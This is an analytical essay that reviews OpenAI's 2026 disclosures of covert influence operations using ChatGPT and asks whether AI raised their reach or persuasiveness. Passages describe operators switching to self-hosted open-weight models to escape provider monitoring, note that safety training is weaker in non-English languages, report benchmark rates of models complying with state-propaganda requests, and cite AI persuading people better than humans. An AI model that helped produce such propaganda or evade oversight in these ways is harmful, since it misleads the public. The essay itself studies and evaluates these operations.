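The "Tech and Tariffs" case in OpenAI's June 2026 report included accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI was itself the target and wrote that the activity "should raise concerns", but still rated the case in Category 1, with little or no engagement on most posts. OpenAI gave "Data Center Bandwagon" no separate rating and said only that it had found no meaningful breakout beyond the operation's own activity.

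In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described the International Burke Institute (IBI), the supposed institute that filled its website with other people's research. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The institute also published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site, and few people saw them. OpenAI still put the operation at the low end of Category 3, apparently because its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. That is a weak reason to rank it above Helgoland Bite, which had over 27,000 followers on a single X account, and OpenAI did not show that either operation's audience was real.

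Two operations that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026 reached further. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them Dark Clark, from Russia, and Bogus Bylines, from Iran. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reported ratings of 5 for the Russian operation and 4 for the Iranian one. The article calls these severity scores, but they measure how far the material travelled.

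Dark Clark's operators worked across Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation, and also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They ran a Social Research Center through an invented woman called Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and that its local employees seem to have done their research in good faith, without knowing that they worked for Russians. The center produced more than 60 articles, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026).

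The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors and, to a lesser extent, to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. In Ecuador, the outlet Lupa Media fact-checked a video that falsely accused the government of recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine.

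A hoax in Peru took the operation to Category 5. The operators said they had posed as Lima's education authority and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that the Peruvian outlet Extra reported one such event at a school. After a Polish news report on the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country, which met the Category 5 requirement that a politician take up the story.

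The operation arguably also fits Category 6, since a school that holds an event because of a forged email has taken "concrete action". OpenAI may have reserved that category for actions that follow from the spread of a story. Either way, the rating describes the operation's most successful hoax, whereas the figures for STORM-2035 describe a typical tweet. OpenAI also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. It was able to confirm that the Peruvian and Polish stories existed, which is much better evidence than the operators' reports to their bosses.

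The Bogus Bylines operation used seven invented journalists to offer news sites articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook. One persona did not have to persuade an editor, because it posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts beforehand. The Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, is a stronger example of an outlet accepting the personas' work, because it published at least 21 articles by four of them, according to an NBC News count that NPR cites. It has since removed their author pages.

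The same operators also posted batches of comments on social media, which few people liked or answered. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the commenting separately, in Category 2, and concluded from the 30 covert operations it had exposed that those that place material in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. Part of that pattern follows from the scale itself, which assigns Category 4 to material that mainstream media amplify, however few people read it. Johnson notes that Bogus Bylines' articles also often drew few comments or reactions. A High Five video with a million real views would probably have had a larger audience than many of those articles, but would still have ranked two categories lower.

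## Whether AI made the operations more effective

Uplift is the difference AI makes to an operation, compared with the same operators working without it. Reach is a poor guide to uplift, because a successful operation may have done just as well without AI, and AI may save operators a lot of work even when the operation fails.

AI could help an influence operation in at least four ways. It could let the same staff produce more posts, improve their writing in a language they know badly, bring the material to more people outside the operation, or make it more persuasive.

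In the six cases, operators mostly used ChatGPT to write comments and tweets in bulk and to produce text in foreign languages. The evidence that this saved work or helped with language is indirect. The operators kept asking for this help, so they presumably found it useful, but OpenAI did not estimate how many hours it saved them. OpenAI published figures on reach but none on persuasion.

### Nimmo's argument

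Nimmo told reporters in June 2025 that OpenAI had not generally seen the operations get more engagement because of AI. He said that for these operations "better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes", according to the story that KPBS republished.

He seems to reason that AI did not raise engagement, since the operators used it and few real people engaged with their posts. But engagement might have been even lower without AI, and OpenAI had no comparison with the same operations run without it.

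The comparison hardly matters, however, where reach was tiny. A typical STORM-2035 tweet had at most 350 views, so AI cannot have added more than that. Nimmo's conclusion is therefore well supported for STORM-2035 and for most of Uncle Spam's posts on X. It is much less certain for Sneer Review and High Five, whose apparent engagement may have been partly real. If real people watched High Five's most popular videos and the AI-written comments helped attract them, AI did widen the operation's reach.

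Nimmo also said that OpenAI had largely disrupted the operations in their early stages. That would explain low engagement whether or not AI was helping, since a new channel needs time to find an audience. This explanation fits High Five, whose TikTok channels were only a few months old, but not STORM-2035, which OpenAI had already banned the year before.

OpenAI can also only count the operators it catches. Sneer Review's operators described their operation to ChatGPT in a performance review, which more careful operators would have avoided. If careless operators are also bad at building an audience, OpenAI's cases understate how much AI can help competent operators.

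DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, may have been one such operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a study from Clemson University and the University of Zurich, examines the site, which used an OpenAI model in 2023, before OpenAI began its series of threat reports. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated the site's false story that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts.

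AI could also have saved the operators a lot of labour even if their posts got little engagement. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) report in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* that Russia's Internet Research Agency employed a team of 400 during the 2016 US election and at its height published almost 1,000 items a week, or about two and a half per person. At a dozen tweets per request, STORM-2035's operators could have obtained 1,000 tweets from ChatGPT in 84 requests.

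The comparison overstates AI's advantage, because the agency's staff also made memes, wrote blogs and ran Facebook groups. But drafting short posts clearly no longer requires a large staff. An operator who saves on writers can spend the money on a second operation, or on approaching people one at a time, and neither would show up in the first operation's engagement figures. Nimmo's remark is sound as a cautious statement about reach, but it gives no reason to think that AI was useless to the operators.

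### Models that operators run themselves

In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (6 June 2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier thought reports like OpenAI's offered only a "brief window" on malicious use. He wrote that the models had not been good enough a year earlier, and that a year later the operators would run models locally, where OpenAI could not see them.

His dates were wrong in both directions. DC Weekly was already using AI in 2023, and OpenAI was still banning influence operators from ChatGPT in October 2026. But he was right that some operators would leave ChatGPT, and they seem to have left sooner than he predicted.

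The best evidence comes from CopyCop, a network of imitation news sites that spreads stories for the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516. Recorded Future concluded in 2025 that CopyCop's operators were hosting their own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 models, which are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them without the developer being able to monitor their use.

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) tested this attribution on 2,646 French articles from 84 of the sites. Seven models rewrote these articles and 2,385 human-written ones from the press group that owns the newspaper Ouest-France. The method assumes that a model rewriting a text will change AI-written prose less than human prose. All three Llama 3 models changed the sites' articles less than the press group's, as expected if the attribution is correct. So did Mistral, which showed the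 largest difference, and Zephyr, a model built on Mistral. Gemma changed the sites' articles more, and Qwen showed no significant difference.

The test is therefore stronger evidence that AI wrote the articles than it is of which model was used. It also can't show where the model ran, so the claim that the operators hosted it themselves still rests on Recorded Future's report. Whether they used Llama or Mistral matters little to Schneier's argument, since they could have downloaded either.

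The people behind DC Weekly may have made the move he predicted. Wack and colleagues cite Recorded Future's earlier work on CopyCop when they describe the sites that succeeded DC Weekly. If the same people ran DC Weekly and CopyCop, they switched from an OpenAI model in 2023 to their own models by 2025.

When operators leave ChatGPT to run their own models, investigators lose access to private drafts and office documents, but careless publishing can still reveal a lot. Icard and colleagues found stray model output on 50 of the 84 sites, including notes about the instructions behind an article. One article was published with a checklist of ten instructions, which included rewriting the source in French, condemning Emmanuel Macron and presenting Vladimir Putin favourably.

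Small models can also do much of the work. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, gave eight political personas to four models that can run on consumer hardware, and had them reply to 180 Reddit discussions. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal. The models' median scores for staying in character were between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, though one of the four models did the scoring and no human checked it. When the models answered a counter-argument, the share of far-left and far-right replies that counted as extreme rose from 42–64 per cent to 69–85 per cent, depending on the model.

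Olejnik concludes that small organisations, or even individuals, can now automate the production of political messages. He did not measure whether the messages would reach or persuade anyone, so his result applies only to the cost of producing them.

Operators who stay with hosted models may also meet little resistance. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models from 8 providers by asking them to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. The integrity score, which is the share of responses that neither preserved the claim nor made it worse, ranged from 9.3 per cent for Mistral's Ministral 14B to 91.0 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol preserved the claim in 44.5 per cent of its responses and never made it worse.

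The benchmark measures whether an operator can get help, and Quelle and colleagues say it does not measure the effect on audiences. It probably overstates how often models would refuse the six operations. Most of the operations' requests were for ordinary-looking opinions, and OpenAI's models complied with at least 95 per cent of the benign political requests in a control test. The benchmark's prompts were also all in English, while several of the six operations worked in Chinese, Persian or Russian, and safety training tends to be weaker in languages other than English.

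If cautious operators move to their own models first, the operators OpenAI catches will increasingly be the careless ones. Its engagement figures would become less representative each year, even if they were all accurate.

### DC Weekly before and after AI

DC Weekly began using AI after it had already been publishing without it, which allows something close to the comparison that Nimmo lacked. Until 20 September 2023 it copied articles from other sites almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, an American far-right site, and the Russian state outlet RT. After that date it published rewritten versions of stories from Fox News and Russian state media. Some still contained notes from the model, including one that named OpenAI's GPT-3.

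Wack and colleagues examined 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site began using AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its more active period before the switch. The researchers left the two months just before the switch out of the comparison because output had dropped then, and counting them would have exaggerated the increase.

This is good evidence that output rose in a real campaign, but weaker evidence that AI caused the rise. Copying and pasting, the old method, takes very little work, so it would be odd for a switch to rewriting to more than double production. The operators may have automated the whole site at the same time. Leaked notes suggest that they also used AI to rate the importance of possible source articles, which could have sped up selection. Wack and colleagues accept that other internal changes may have contributed.

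AI gave the operators more freedom over what they published. They could translate Russian state media into English and rewrite a mainstream article in the cynical tone they wanted, instead of searching for one that already had it. Wack and colleagues also report that topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45 on their measure. They averaged the scores of individual articles, so the increase shows that each article mixed more topics on average, not necessarily that the site covered a wider range.

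To test persuasion and credibility, the researchers then showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten after. Articles from both periods moved readers towards the author's view. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

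AI therefore seems to have raised volume without a noticeable loss of quality, which could matter a lot to an operation that needs a full and regularly updated site. The result probably applies best to operations like CopyCop, and less well to High Five's ten-word comments. It also does not show whether AI increased reach, since the researchers gave the survey participants the articles to read. The yacht story does not show this either, because Wack and colleagues describe the site's most successful falsehoods as carefully crafted, and think the mass of rewritten news served mainly to make the site look genuine.

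### Persuasion experiments

The largest experiments on AI persuasion have produced much bigger effects than any in OpenAI's cases. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each discussed politics with one of 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points further than a 200-word message from the same model, an advantage of 41 per cent, which implies that the message alone moved them about 7 points. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

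These figures measure the AI's total effect, compared with no persuasion at all, whereas uplift depends on what a human in its place would have achieved. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring uplift by comparing AI with people. AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary participants did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters.

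AI's advantage came largely from speed and length. AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to a human pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. It was still roughly twice as persuasive as the ordinary participants in the earlier round, so it might help an operation staffed by amateurs even in short exchanges.

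Little of this applies to the six operations. Their operators mostly posted tweets and comments, which leave no room for the facts that made AI persuasive in conversation. The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid. Conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, while a Filipino user scrolling past a comment about "Princess Fiona" looks at it for perhaps a second. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the study conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that for mass persuasion the number of people exposed may matter more than how persuasive each message is.

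The effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who returned after five to ten months. That may not matter to an operation trying to swing an election a week away.

These experiments are most relevant to VAGue Focus, because its operators wanted to hold private conversations. A later operation with better access to its targets could use AI to keep up many such conversations at once. It would not need ChatGPT to do this. In the 2025 experiments, extra training raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that, besides changing opinions, AI could get people to sign real petitions and donate money.

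Comment flooding may instead work through repetition. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the illusory truth effect, in which people more readily believe a claim after seeing it several times. Operators have long exploited this by posting the same message from many accounts, and AI lets them vary the wording. An experiment on a single message or conversation would not measure any benefit from repetition. Nimmo's engagement figures would also miss it, because a person can read thirty similar comments without replying to any.

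### Reach and the October 2026 cases

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad assessment of risks from general-purpose AI, found measurable effects on beliefs in experiments but little evidence that AI-generated content was manipulating people at scale, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. This finding agrees with Nimmo's remark but has the same limitation, because few researchers can observe both an operation's use of AI and its effect on an audience.

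Simulation offers one way around this. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social network of up to 100,000 agents and compares runs with and without influence operators. It does not present the result as an estimate of real persuasion. Because the baseline has no operators, the comparison measures the effect of a whole campaign. Isolating the uplift from AI would require a baseline with the same operators working without AI.

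Chatbots may also widen an operation's reach by repeating its material to users. Miller's *AI Manipulation* reports that the British think tank Demos tested five leading models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian operation. Of 3,000 responses, 16.6 per cent served the operation's aim, and another 30.9 per cent discussed its claims without warning about the source. The test does not show how many people ask chatbots about such claims. But an operation can gain reach this way even if its operators don't use AI, and neither ChatGPT bans nor engagement counts would capture that reach.

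People, rather than AI, did much of the work behind the wider reach of Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. Bot Mutiny reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see Dark Clark's operators using its models to create campaign content. Much of what their front organisation published appears to have been its employees' own research rather than AI-generated text, according to Antoniuk. The operation's most successful hoax depended on forged emails, a method that long predates ChatGPT.

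Bogus Bylines is harder to judge. Its operators used AI for both their articles and their largely ignored comments, so the articles probably reached more people mainly because the outlets that ran them already had audiences. AI may still have widened the articles' reach by helping the operators get into those outlets, since an editor might accept a fluent pitch from a stranger but reject a clumsy one. OpenAI published no comparison with pitches the operators wrote without AI, so the size of this effect is unknown.
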